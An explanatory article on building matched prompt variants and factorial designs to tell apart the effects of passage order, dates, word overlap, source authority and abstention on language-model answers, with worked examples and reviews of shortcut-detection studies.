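# Designing prompt variants that separate recency, word matching, authority and uncertainty handling in language models

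## Why does a correct answer not show what caused it?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue or answer a prompt. People who test these models usually count correct answers, but the count doesn't show why the model gave them. Besides the evidence in a prompt, a model can respond to the order of the passages, their dates, their wording and the sources they name. To find out which feature produced an answer, testers write matched versions of the same prompt and compare the model's answers.

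Suppose someone asks a model "What time does the Mill Street office close?" and supplies two notes that disagree.

> *Visitor comment, 4 March.* They shut up shop there at 5 p.m., I think. I'm going by the bank next door.
>
> *Official notice, Facilities Department, 2 November.* The Mill Street office closes at 6 p.m. The door log shows staff locking up at 6 p.m. every working day last month.

The right answer is 6 p.m., because the second note is based on a record of the office's own door, while the first is based on the hours of a different business. A model that weighed this evidence would answer "6 p.m.", but so would one that chose the passage that came last, had the latest date, shared the most words with the question, or carried the official header. The model may also favour "6 p.m." for questions about closing times, regardless of the notes.

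| What decides the answer | Prompt as above | Notes in the opposite order | Times exchanged between the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last text | 6 p.m. | 5 p.m. | 5 p.m. |
| Latest date | 6 p.m. | 6 p.m. | 5 p.m. |
| Matching words | 6 p.m. | 6 p.m. | 5 p.m. |
| Official source | 6 p.m. | 6 p.m. | 5 p.m. |
| Evidence | 6 p.m. | 6 p.m. | 5 p.m. |
| Preference for "6 p.m." | 6 p.m. | 6 p.m. | 6 p.m. |
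| *Correct answer* | *6 p.m.* | *6 p.m.* | *5 p.m.* |

Reversing the notes shows whether a model follows the last text, and swapping the two times (so that the door log now shows 5 p.m.) shows whether it prefers "6 p.m." Date, wording, source and evidence still support the same answer in every column, so separating their effects requires further versions in which they support different answers. A real model need not follow any single rule, because several features may each slightly influence its answer.

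Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf (2025) argue in *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)* that saying a model is right for the right reasons is a claim about what in the input caused its answer. Checking whether the answer is correct cannot establish that cause. In their example, a chatbot is asked whether a mobster who starts collecting money at 4:30 will have time to eat before 7. The mobster must collect $10,000 at about $800 a stop, and getting from one stop to the next takes ten minutes. Thirteen stops take about two hours, so the correct answer is yes. The chatbot answered yes, but it calculated that the collection would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, which would run to 7:50.

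The problem persists in stronger models. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, used expert labels to build an automatic judge of how frontier models reach their answers to hard science questions. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers scored as correct came from what they class as an invalid shortcut, such as guessing a formula and checking that it fits. One model, asked to find six consecutive primes from their 32-digit product, took the sixth root and tried nearby primes until a product matched. That example is debatable because a matching product proves the answer, so whether the method is a shortcut depends on what the question was meant to test. The judge also makes errors. Its verdicts matched the experts' on about 75% of solutions, and its error rates imply that the experts had accepted roughly a third of the solutions it flagged.

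### Terms for taking a prompt apart

The question about the office, with its evidence, is one *item*. Each of the three prompts in the table is a *variant* of that item, a version that differs from the others in stated ways. A *battery* is a set of variants over many items that a tester designs to tell possible causes of an answer apart. A *cue* is any feature of the prompt that could push the model towards an answer, such as the official header.

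A *confound* is a second feature that changes along with the one being tested, so either could explain the result. Confounds are easy to create by accident. For example, a tester who wants to know whether the header matters might replace the official notice with a chatty forum post that gives the same time. This changes the source, but also the vocabulary and probably the length, any of which could cause a different answer.

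The remedy is a *minimal pair*, two variants that differ in only one feature. The term comes from linguistics, where it means two words with different meanings that differ by a single sound, like "bat" and "pat" (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*). *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses such a pair to define shortcut reasoning, in which the model gets the answer right with a hint in the prompt and wrong once the experimenter removes the hint. This definition is useful but slightly too broad. If a model gets a question right half the time whatever the prompt, one run with a useless hint and one run without it will meet the definition a quarter of the time.

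"Recency" covers two cues that must be separated before anyone can test it. *Presentation order* is where a piece of information appears in the prompt. *Event date* is when the reported fact is said to hold, or when someone published it. Ordinary text rarely separates the two. In the office prompt the November note also comes last, as the latest entry does in most logs and chronicles. Gardner and colleagues found this problem in DROP, a reading test whose questions about wars often ask which of two events came first. The questions typically followed the order of the paragraph, so a model could answer from position without using the dates. The researchers therefore separately changed the order of the events in the question, their order in the passage, and the dates themselves. The model they tested scored 47.3 on these re-ordered items and 67.5 on items with extra reasoning steps (both on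 F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer). The 47.3 combines all the re-ordered items, so it does not show whether position or date caused the lower score.

Order, date, wording and source are features of the prompt, whereas uncertainty handling is something the model does. It may answer flatly, hedge, ask for what is missing or decline. To test this, the tester has to remove information from the prompt and observe the response. If both times are removed from the office notes, the door log still shows that staff lock up, but not when. A careful model will then point out that the notes give no closing time, while a model that favours "6 p.m." may well give that answer anyway.

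Models may also guess because the prompt does not offer abstaining as an option. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Ren and colleagues added an instruction that discouraged shortcuts and allowed the model to abstain. Abstention rose from 0% to 27.3% and accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, while the share of answers both correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%. Because one instruction made both changes, the figures cannot separate their effects. The researchers also did not remove any facts from the problems, so the experiment measures willingness to abstain, which is only part of noticing that something is missing.

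The office item has a correct answer because the door log settles it. If the tester removes the log and the remark about the bank, and gives both notes the same date and kind of source, no one can tell whether the note with 5 p.m. or the one with 6 p.m. is right, so accuracy can't be measured. The tester can still reverse the notes and count how often the model's choice changes. A change shows that order influenced the model, but it isn't an error, since the model had to pick one.

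*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made similar comparisons with CheckList, a method borrowed from software testing. Some CheckList tests are simple questions with known answers. Others are invariance tests, which change the input in a way that should not affect the model's output, and directional tests, which change it in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make a sentiment rating more positive. Invariance and directional tests need no answer key because they compare one output with another.

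### Recall, heuristics and guesses in one set of correct answers

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) studied the simple task of finishing a sentence such as "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A language model can answer "Sweden" because it has stored that fact, or because the name sounds Swedish. They collected four kinds of completions separately for each model.

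| Category | How the researchers identified it | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | The next word does not complete a fact | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | A suitable kind of answer, but unstable when the query changes its wording | 3,282 | 2,822 |
| Heuristics recall | Stable across at least five wordings, with an invented subject and one surface cue | 8,352 | 9,224 |
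| Exact fact recall | Stable across at least five wordings, correct, with a well-known subject and no surface cue found | 1,322 | 5,995 |

The counts are the sizes of the collections and do not measure how often each process occurs. "Stable" means that the answer is among the model's top three predictions for that many wordings. The surface cues resemble those in the office example. A model may match words, as when GPT-2 XL completed "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell". It may rely on the sound of a person's name. Or it may have what the researchers call prompt bias, completing "was born in" with "London" whoever the subject is, much as it might answer "6 p.m." to a question about closing times.

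When a person with a Japanese-sounding name really is a Japanese citizen, a model can give the right answer by recalling the fact or by guessing from the name, and the completion doesn't show which it did. Invented names rule out recall because there is no real person to remember. To test exact recall, the researchers kept only well-known subjects for which their filters found no heuristic.

They also re-examined 1,209 correct completions by GPT-2 XL that earlier researchers had used to study how models retrieve facts. Of these, 510 may rest on a heuristic, mostly prompt bias. They also counted 365, some of them among the 510, about subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised, judging by Wikipedia page views. That left about 478, or two in five, as plausible cases of recall. Some of those may still be guesses, because guesses can be detected only by varying the wording, and the dataset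 has only one wording per fact.

These figures are uncertain. A filter can show that a heuristic was available, but not that the model used it, and the researchers found cases the filters missed. The models are also small and old by now. Still, the mixture had consequences for research that assumed correct answers came from recall. Causal tracing, a method for locating stored facts, disturbs the model's processing of the subject and then restores its internal states one at a time to see which of them bring the answer back. States in the middle layers stood out clearly when every completion was exact recall, but not when the completions were only guesses or only heuristics. A blend of 1,000 completions, only 330 of them exact recall, gave much the same result as exact recall alone, so an average over correct answers can describe a pattern that holds for only a minority of them.

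### Earlier tests for shortcuts

Much of the early work used natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model that never saw the premise. It still did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets, and on the largest, SNLI, it scored 69% against 34%. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) traced such results to the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses, such as adding "not" to make a contradiction. A current version of this test shows a model only the choices of a multiple-choice item, without the question, and *BenchMarker* (2026) includes it in a toolkit for finding flawed benchmarks. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time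 Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found that all 12 of their models scored well above chance this way, with GPT-5 at 55.7% on school science questions. The models' written reasoning suggests, however, that they often worked out the missing question, which is more than a shallow shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a dataset called HANS to test for word matching. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it uses the same words. BERT, a leading model of the time, scored 84% on an ordinary test set. On the word-overlap items in HANS, it scored 95% where overlap gives the right answer and 16% where it gives the wrong one. Retraining with similar examples largely fixed this, which suggested that the training data was a main cause.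 HANS is still used with newer models. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) applies it to LLaMA and Qwen, and *UNMASK* (2026) uses it to check a method that searches for shortcuts automatically. Dataset builders now also run word-matching programs on their own data. One such program scored 56.95% on the unfiltered items of *SEA-NLI* (2026) and 39.66% on the final hard set.

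Contrast sets extended the paired idea to other tasks. Gardner and colleagues had experts make small edits to existing test questions, typically so that the correct answer changed, and model scores fell on all ten datasets, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. People did about as well on the edited questions as on the originals in two of the four datasets checked, and somewhat worse in the other two. CheckList found that commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed at least 90% of the time on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Later researchers automated some of the experts' work. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, mined existing datasets for 820 questions in pairs, where both questions offer the same two choices but have different answers. A model that ignored the question could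 do no better than chance. The ranking of 12 models hardly changed from the original questions to these, and they concluded that the models' high ranks did not come mainly from reading the choices alone. A model that *can* answer without the question may still use the question when it is there, and the same distinction applies to every cue in the office prompt. Stable rankings are limited evidence, though, because a shortcut that all 12 models used equally would leave the order unchanged.

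## How does crossing the cues separate their effects?

The office question so far has three prompts: the original, one with the notes reversed, and one with their times exchanged. A fourth prompt with both changes covers the remaining combination. Comparing a model's answers to all four separates its tendency to follow the last text, its tendency to follow the official notice, and any preference for "6 p.m."

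This arrangement is a factorial design. A *factor* is a cue that the tester varies, and its *levels* are the settings it takes. Here the factors are the position of the official notice (first or last) and the time it gives (5 or 6 p.m.). A *cell* is one combination of levels, or one variant of the item in a battery. The tester crosses the factors by including every cell.

| What decides the answer | Notice last, gives 6 p.m. | Notice first, gives 6 p.m. | Notice last, gives 5 p.m. | Notice first, gives 5 p.m. |
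|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last text | 6 p.m. | 5 p.m. | 5 p.m. | 6 p.m. |
| Official source | 6 p.m. | 6 p.m. | 5 p.m. | 5 p.m. |
| Preference for "6 p.m." | 6 p.m. | 6 p.m. | 6 p.m. | 6 p.m. |

No two of these causes produce the same four answers. As before, date, wording and evidence all go with the official source.

A tester measures each cause with a *contrast*, the difference between two averages of cells. The tester runs each prompt many times and records how often the model answers "6 p.m." To measure the pull of the notice, the tester averages the two cells where the notice gives 6 p.m. and subtracts the average of the two where it gives 5 p.m. The notice comes first once and last once in each pair, so a tendency to follow the last text adds equally to both averages and cancels. A preference for "6 p.m." cancels too. *Counterbalancing* means using every assignment of answers to positions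 and roles equally often, so that unwanted preferences cancel. To measure the pull of the last text, the tester compares the cells where the last text gives 6 p.m. with those where it gives 5 p.m.

When cues are crossed, every prompt helps estimate the effect of every cue, so each prompt provides more information than it would if cues were changed one at a time. Crossing also shows a cue's effect across several settings of the other cues, and this can differ a lot from its effect in a single setting. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, crossed five optional changes to the design and training of a small language model. One of them, an attention gate, lowered the model's prediction error by 0.019 when it was the only change. Averaged over combinations of the other four, it raised the error by 0.0018, which is within the noise.

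### Four cells and their arithmetic

In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) applied the four-cell design to Google's Gemma 4-e4b. Each prompt contains two short blocks that recommend different project-management words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and then a question about which to use. Fitch gives one block the role Recent and the other the role Stale. Of 15 candidate word pairs, 13 passed the checks. Fitch tested them under ten conditions, which differ in the wording of the blocks. Six conditions need four prompts per pair, and the other four need eight because their two sentence patterns can swap places, so each pair needs 56 prompts. Fitch used 784 forward passes (single runs of the model over a prompt), which fits 14 pairs, one of which Fitch later excluded.

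Fitch took the probabilities the model gave to "Waterfall" and "Agile" as the next word, rather than having it write out an answer, and calculated the natural logarithm of their ratio. The result is in *nats*. Zero means the words are equally likely, +1 means odds of 2.72 to 1 for "Waterfall" (73%), and +2 means 7.4 to 1 (88%). Negative values favour "Agile".

The values below are reconstructed by solving the formulas backwards from four averages that Fitch reports for condition T5b, in which the heading and the sentence of each block both express its role. Each value is an average over 13 word pairs, with "Agile" and "Waterfall" standing for the two words of each pair.

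| Cell | First block | Last block | Lean towards "Waterfall", in nats | Chance of "Waterfall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | Stale: Agile | Recent: Waterfall | 0.803 | 69% |
| e2 | Recent: Waterfall | Stale: Agile | 1.311 | 79% |
| e3 | Stale: Waterfall | Recent: Agile | −0.775 | 32% |
| e4 | Recent: Agile | Stale: Waterfall | −1.327 | 21% |

Each effect uses all four numbers and differs only in the signs.

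| Effect | Formula | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word preference | (e1 + e2 + e3 + e4) / 4 | (0.803 + 1.311 − 0.775 − 1.327) / 4 | 0.003 |
| Source framing | (e1 + e2 − e3 − e4) / 4 | (0.803 + 1.311 + 0.775 + 1.327) / 4 | 1.054 |
| Serial position | (e1 − e2 − e3 + e4) / 4 | (0.803 − 1.311 + 0.775 − 1.327) / 4 | −0.265 |
| Residual check | (e1 − e2 + e3 − e4) / 4 | (0.803 − 1.311 − 0.775 + 1.327) / 4 | 0.011 |

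"Waterfall" has the Recent role in e1 and e2, so the framing formula adds those cells and subtracts the others. The positive framing result means the model favored whichever word the Recent block recommended. "Waterfall" comes last in e1 and e4, and the negative position result means the model favored the word recommended in the first block.

The residual check compares prompts that open with the Stale block with prompts that open with the Recent one. The residual would differ from zero if, for example, the model's preference for the word "Waterfall" were stronger when the Stale block came first, which there is no obvious reason to expect. Fitch excluded any pair with a residual above 0.50 in any condition. "Spec/Brief" failed in T5b, at 0.602, so the exclusion rule partly explains the low average residual there, as Fitch acknowledges. The rule made little difference, though, because putting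 the pair back would raise the average only to about 0.05.

All four results are *half-effects*, distances from the midpoint to either level, so the full gap between the levels is twice as large. Moving "Waterfall" from the Stale block to the Recent one changes the lean by 2.108 nats, which multiplies its odds by about eight. Moving it from the first block to the last changes the lean by 0.530 nats, which divides its odds by about 1.7. Anyone comparing such figures between papers has to check whether they are half or full effects.

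Framing therefore had about four times the effect of position in this condition. In a pair-by-pair comparison, the framing effect was larger by 0.774 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.585 to 0.966. The ratio is not fixed for the model, though. In a similar condition with different sentences, it was roughly 2.5 to 1, with a framing effect of about 0.52 and a position effect of −0.205.

### Why reversing the order is not enough

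Many testers run each prompt in both orders and average the results. In the table above, this means using only e1 and e2. Their average, 1.057, is the framing effect plus the word preference, because "Waterfall" has the Recent role in both. In T5b, word preferences barely change the overall average because they happen to average almost zero across the 13 pairs.

Word preferences do not always average out. In pilot data, Fitch found that they alone produced an artificial swing of 1.58 nats when the design did not counterbalance the words. The pilot did not meet Fitch's standard for the main results, so the figure only illustrates how large the problem can get. For example, a model that ignores the sources might lean 0.79 nats towards "Waterfall" in every prompt. Always putting "Waterfall" in the Recent block would then give a measured preference of 0.79 for recent sources, and always putting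 it in the Stale block would give −0.79. The 1.58-nat difference comes entirely from the word preference. With all four cells, the framing formula gives (0.79 + 0.79 − 0.79 − 0.79) / 4, which is zero.

Reversing the blocks keeps word preference out of the position estimate. The preference is the same in e1 and e2, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Half their difference is −0.254, close to the −0.265 from all four cells. Fitch's description of the pilot artefact as indistinguishable from a position effect holds only for a test that never reverses the blocks. Reversal does not separate the effect of the source from that of the word.

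Counterbalancing can hide real preferences when the tester records choices instead of probabilities. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) measured which sources models trust when two tables disagree, using every order of the tables. Models with a stronger position bias showed weaker source preferences (a rank correlation of −0.4), as one would expect if a source preference has to outweigh position bias to change the answer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes the same problem in panels of models that judge pairs of responses. If a judge's verdict flips with the order, the pair counts as no preference, which removes the effect of position but also any real preference the judge had in that pair. By its estimate, one Gemma judge followed the first position in about 88% of its choices, so little of its real preference could be measured. Noise can't explain all of that judge's flips, because a judge that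 picks its favourite with probability *p* each time, regardless of order, flips with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds one half.

An average near the midpoint can also come from either balanced views or a consistent preference for one label. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two options each, and swapped the option labels in half of the 40 runs. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 40 runs, whichever way the options were labelled, so its average was exactly 0.50, the same as for a model with balanced views. Through its subscription client, Opus's usual letter was the same under both labellings on 61% of the dilemmas. This fell to 39% through the plain programming interface and 22% with reasoning switched on. An indifferent model would reach about 34% by chance.

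Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of such locked items beside every average. Fitch's formulas already preserve this information, because a model that always chose the first block would score zero on framing but strongly negative on position, while an indifferent model would score zero on both. The averages still need a count of the items leaning each way, since some may lean towards the first block and others towards the last. In T5b, ten of the 13 pairs leaned towards the first block and three leaned slightly towards the last.

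### How the wording changes the position effect

Fitch found a preference for the first block in all ten conditions, but its size varied about fivefold, from −0.172 to −0.884. The two blocks disagreed in the same way throughout, while their headings and wording varied. Some headings were neutral, such as "Document A", and others stated the role. The sentences were identical apart from the answer word, differently worded, or worded to express the role.

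| Headings | Sentences | Position effect with the phrase "is [answer]" | Position effect without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Identical | −0.485 | −0.884 |
| Neutral | Differently worded | −0.377 | −0.635 |
| Role | Identical | −0.679 | −0.569 |
| Role | Differently worded | −0.172 | −0.482 |
| Role | Expressing the role | −0.205 | −0.265 |

In the two rows with differently worded sentences, only one block contained the phrase. A tester who used a single wording could have reported any of these ten numbers as the model's position bias, so Fitch advises against quoting a figure from one template.

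The columns test whether the model might prefer the first block because it copies from the first match when both "is Agile" and "is Waterfall" appear. If so, removing the phrase should weaken the preference. With neutral headings and identical sentences, removing it made the preference 0.400 nats stronger. With role headings, the preference became 0.110 nats weaker, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The preference was stronger without the phrase in four of the five rows, so copying from this phrase is a poor explanation.

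The reason the preference grew is less clear, because removing a phrase means rewriting the sentence. In the role-expressing sentences, "the required configuration is Agile" became "Agile is the required configuration", which also moved the answer from the end of the sentence to the beginning. Rewording alone can change a model's answers, so such a comparison needs a paraphrase baseline.

Fitch's preferred explanation is that word-for-word repetition between the blocks increases the first block's influence. Without the phrase, identical sentences under neutral headings gave −0.884 and differently worded ones gave −0.635. However, Fitch averaged the result for differently worded sentences over both ways of assigning them to the blocks, while identical sentences have only one arrangement. That averaging alone could have reduced the effect. Fitch notes this in the limitations, and it weakens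 the conclusion, which the abstract states without qualification.

### Aliasing: when two causes share one contrast

Identical wording and the lack of extra averaging always occur together in that comparison, so the data cannot separate their effects. Statisticians call this *aliasing*. Adding more prompts of the same kind only makes the estimate of the combined effect more precise.

The main result has the same problem. In Fitch's prompts the Recent block is also an informal "Team Update", and the Stale block is also the "Official Guideline". The framing effect of 1.054 therefore measures recency *against* authority. Write R for the pull of being new and A for the pull of being official, both as half-effects. If the two simply add, the result is

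R − A = 1.054

and many pairs of values satisfy it. The model might care about newness alone (R = 1.054, A = 0), or respond strongly to both (R = 2, A = 0.946). It might even avoid official sources. What the result does establish is that the informal update beat the official guideline. That is the opposite of the danger Fitch warns of in the introduction, where an outdated official document overrides an informal correction. "Recent" also needs care, because the blocks express newness in phrases like "newly updated" and "effective now" and carry no dates.

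Adding cells that pair a new official guideline with an old informal note would separate R from A. These cells would again use both orders and both assignments of the words, raising the number of prompts per word pair from four to eight. They measure R + A, while the existing cells measure R − A, which is 1.054. If R + A were 1.5, for example, R would be half of 1.5 + 1.054, or 1.277, and A would be half of 1.5 − 1.054, or 0.223. To check that R and A add, a tester could also pair two official notes of different ages, and an official note with an informal one of the same age.

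Heading and sentence vary together as well, since in T5b both express the role. To divide the 1.054 between them, a tester would cross the two:

| | Neutral sentence | Sentence expressing the role |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral heading** | No framing | Sentence alone |
| **Role heading** | Heading alone | Both, as in T5b |

Fitch names a role heading with a neutral sentence as the missing condition, and rules out a neutral heading with a role-expressing sentence as contradictory. But the second combination seems possible, since a block headed "Document A" can say that official guidelines require Agile. The first already appears in the list of conditions, which includes role headings over neutral sentences. In the eight conditions where Fitch could check for stray role effects, the largest stray effect of any kind was 15.1% of 1.054, or about 0.16 nats. If those headings marked the two blocks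 in the same way as in T5b, the sentences produced most of the effect. This is only a guess to test, because Fitch treats those figures as checks and holds that the data cannot divide the effect between headings and sentences.

### Running half of the cells

Each two-level factor added to a fully crossed design doubles the number of cells. For example, crossing presentation order (A), event date (B), lexical overlap (C), source attribution (D), and whether the deciding fact is present (E) requires 2⁵ = 32 cells for every item.

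A *fractional* design uses only some of the 32 cells in the full design. One such design codes the two levels of each factor as +1 and −1 and keeps the 16 cells where the product of the five codes is +1. This rule is written I = ABCDE and called the *defining relation*, where I is a column of ones. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, explains how to work out which effects the design can't separate. Any column multiplied by itself gives I, so multiplying both sides by A gives A = BCDE. In the chosen cells, the column for presentation order (A) is therefore identical to the column for the interaction of the other four factors, and one contrast measures the sum of the two effects.

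The same multiplication gives the other aliases. Each single factor shares its contrast with the interaction of the remaining four, and each pair shares one with the remaining three:

| Pair | Shares its contrast with | Pair | Shares its contrast with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | CDE | BD | ACE |
| AC | BDE | BE | ACD |
| AD | BCE | CD | ABE |
| AE | BCD | CE | ABD |
| BC | ADE | DE | ABC |

The effects of single factors and pairs are therefore not confounded with one another. To read the A contrast as the effect of order, the tester must assume that the four-way interaction is negligible, which is usually safe. Reading AB as "order matters more when the dates differ" is riskier, because a three-way interaction of wording, source and the missing fact would look the same.

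Sengupta used this half for the five changes to a small model. It consists of five configurations with one change, ten with three and one with all five, so it leaves out the unchanged model, which the half with product −1 would include. Sengupta trained every configuration twice. One pair contrast came out at +0.0108 and +0.0124, well beyond the noise, but it could still be either the pair or its three-way alias. A contrast near zero doesn't prove there is no effect either, because two large aliased effects with opposite signs would cancel. Chavarro Polania (2026), in *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, used the same 16 cells only to screen for single factors and examined interactions in a separate follow-up, which is more cautious.

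The choice of half determines which effects can be separated. *Fractional factorial designs*, a set of university notes, works through a half with the relation I = BCDE. It has the same number of cells, 16, but BC now equals DE, so in the prompt battery the interaction of date and wording would be inseparable from that of source and the missing fact. With only three factors, a half has four cells, and each factor's main effect is inseparable from the interaction of the other two. Fitch's four cells have this structure, since any two of the word's role, its position and the order of the blocks fix the third. The aliasing is harmless there because saying that Waterfall comes last is the same as saying that its block, whether Recent or Stale, comes last.

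Most prompts cost little to run, so running only a fraction of the full design makes sense mainly when people write each variant by hand or each answer takes a long time. Some batteries cannot use a standard fraction. In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) consider prompts that must each contain a fixed number of components, such as three out of ten. That rule excludes most of the cells in a full design and in the usual fractions, so they choose prompts that make all components appear as close to equally often as possible, and do the same for all pairs of components.

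### When the cues do more than add up

An *interaction* is the extent to which one factor's effect depends on the level of another. Suppose the official heading raises the share of "6 p.m." answers by 10 percentage points and last place raises it by 15. If both together raise it by 25, there is no interaction. The interaction equals the result with both cues, minus the results with each cue alone, plus the result with neither.

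Two cues can have a larger effect together than either has alone without interacting. In the example, 25 exceeds both 10 and 15, but it is just their sum. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters to mistake addition for interaction in audits of bias, where many researchers flag a group such as Muslim women if a model treats it worse than women and Muslims separately. The team built 150 datasets from real model answers, keeping the effect of each identity but removing every interaction, so that any flag would be false. Each dataset had 738 combinations to test. The common rule flagged 66.1 of them on average, and at least one in every dataset. The team's method, which adds up the separate effects and tests what is left over, flagged 0.09 on average.

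The common rule also missed real interactions. When Rahul and colleagues planted interactions of known size, their method recovered 84% of them, while the common rule recovered 32%, even with its significance test corrected. The rule measures how far a combination is from the average, so it tends to miss an interaction that changes the answers without increasing that distance.

The common rule flagged 7.1% of combinations and the additive method flagged 3.0% when applied to the actual answers of 13 open models about invented Indian personas. Only about nine combinations per model appeared on both lists. Rahul and colleagues then took single personas and varied two labels across all four combinations, as in Fitch's design. This confirmed an interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation in all 13 models. It also revealed an interaction between caste and class in 12 models, which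 the larger survey had too few personas to detect. The individual flags are less reliable, since only about half reappeared with a fresh sample of personas.

Interactions between features of a prompt can be large. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) crossed three output formats, three personas and three degrees of urgency on 164 programming problems, using five older OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% with a plain prompt. Adding up the separate effects of JSON output, an expert persona and moderate urgency predicted 85.4%, but the three together gave 73.2%, which is 12.2 points lower. All eight triple combinations scored below their predictions on this model, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini averaged slightly above theirs.

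The eight shortfalls are weaker evidence than they look. Each prediction is the sum of three single-change scores minus twice the plain score, so a plain score that was low by chance would inflate all eight predictions. Jadhav and colleagues call the shortfall a three-way interaction, but it also includes any two-way interactions between the features. Prompts with more constraints were also longer, so length is a confound.

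### How the measurement scale creates or hides an interaction

Whether effects add can depend on the unit. Suppose the official heading and last place are each worth exactly 1 nat, and together 2.

| Cues present | Lean, in nats | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 50% |
| Official heading only | 1 | 73% |
| Last place only | 1 | 73% |
| Both | 2 | 88% |

Whether two cues interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose the share of answers favoring one option is 50% with neither cue, 73% with either cue alone and 88% with both. In log-odds, each cue adds about 1 nat and there is no interaction. In percentages, each cue adds 23 points, which predicts 96% with both, so the observed share falls 8 points short. Shares of 50%, 70%, 70% and 90% show the opposite pattern, with no interaction in percentage points but one of about half a nat in log-odds.

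Geoff Loftus described this problem to psychologists in a 1978 article, but Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) found in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* that most of their peers had overlooked it. They illustrate it with a 100 km drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h and from 60 to 70 km/h are equal gains in speed, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second about 14. The effect of adding 10 km/h therefore depends on the starting speed when the outcome is measured as travel time, but not when it is measured as speed.

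Yes-or-no answers and scores near a floor or ceiling are especially prone to this, as *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* also warns. In Jadhav and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning model o3-mini solved 59.8% of the problems with the plain prompt, and single changes each raised this by 20 to 30 points. Three such gains would bring the score to at least 119.8%, so the researchers left the model out of the interaction analysis. Rounding creates interactions too. When Rahul and colleagues rounded their artificial answers to the four or five options of a questionnaire, about three of the 738 combinations stopped being additive even though the researchers had planted no interactions, and their method raised a false alarm in 20% of datasets. A choice between "5 p.m." and "6 p.m." is coarser than that because it has only two options.

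*Propensity Inference* (2026) argues for comparing the strength of cues by odds, the scale on which nats are measured. Going from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both gains of four points, but the odds grow more than fivefold in the first case and by about a sixth in the second. Percentage points are better for estimating how many wrong answers a prompt will cause. A tester can report both measures, and should be wary of an interaction that appears in only one of them.

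An interaction remains under every order-preserving rescaling only if it crosses over, meaning each factor's effect changes direction with the level of the other. Fitch's copy phrase and headings showed this pattern when the sentences were identical. Removing the phrase strengthened the first-position preference under neutral headings but weakened it under role headings. Role headings strengthened the preference when the phrase was present but weakened it when the phrase was absent. The interaction of 0.509 nats is clearly distinguishable from zero, but the crossover is less certain because it depends on differences of 0.110 and 0.194 nats, neither of which Fitch could distinguish from zero with 13 word pairs.

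## How do you tell the effect of a cue from the effect of any rewording?

Crossing the cues separates their effects from one another, but not from the effects of the words that express them. To test whether the official source matters in the office question, a tester has to rewrite the header, perhaps from "Official notice, Facilities Department" to "Visitor comment". If the model switches from "6 p.m." to "5 p.m.", the loss of authority may be the reason. But language models also switch answers when someone changes a few words and keeps the meaning, so the model might have made the same switch if the header had become "Official announcement, Facilities Office".

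Yang, Levy and colleagues argue in *Compared to What?* (2026) that this problem affects every test that changes one feature of a prompt and observes the output. The tester wants to change a variable, such as a patient's gender, but can only change the text, which can express the same change in many ways. The researchers call an intervention that combines the variable with its wording a *compound treatment*, a term borrowed from epidemiology. "The effect of gender" is a single quantity only if every wording of the change would have the same effect, and we can't assume that of a language model. The researchers therefore also make a harmless edit to each prompt, and attribute to the variable only the effect beyond that of the harmless edit.

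Their first example uses MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about medical cases. They selected 919 diagnosis questions in which gender has no clinical relevance and made two variants of each, one with the gender words swapped, such as "he" and "she", and one with a single sentence reworded. A small model from the DeepSeek-R1 family changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender swap and 14.1% after the rewording, a difference that chance could easily explain. Without the rewording for comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like a serious gender bias. A larger model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording, a small difference but one that chance would not easily produce.

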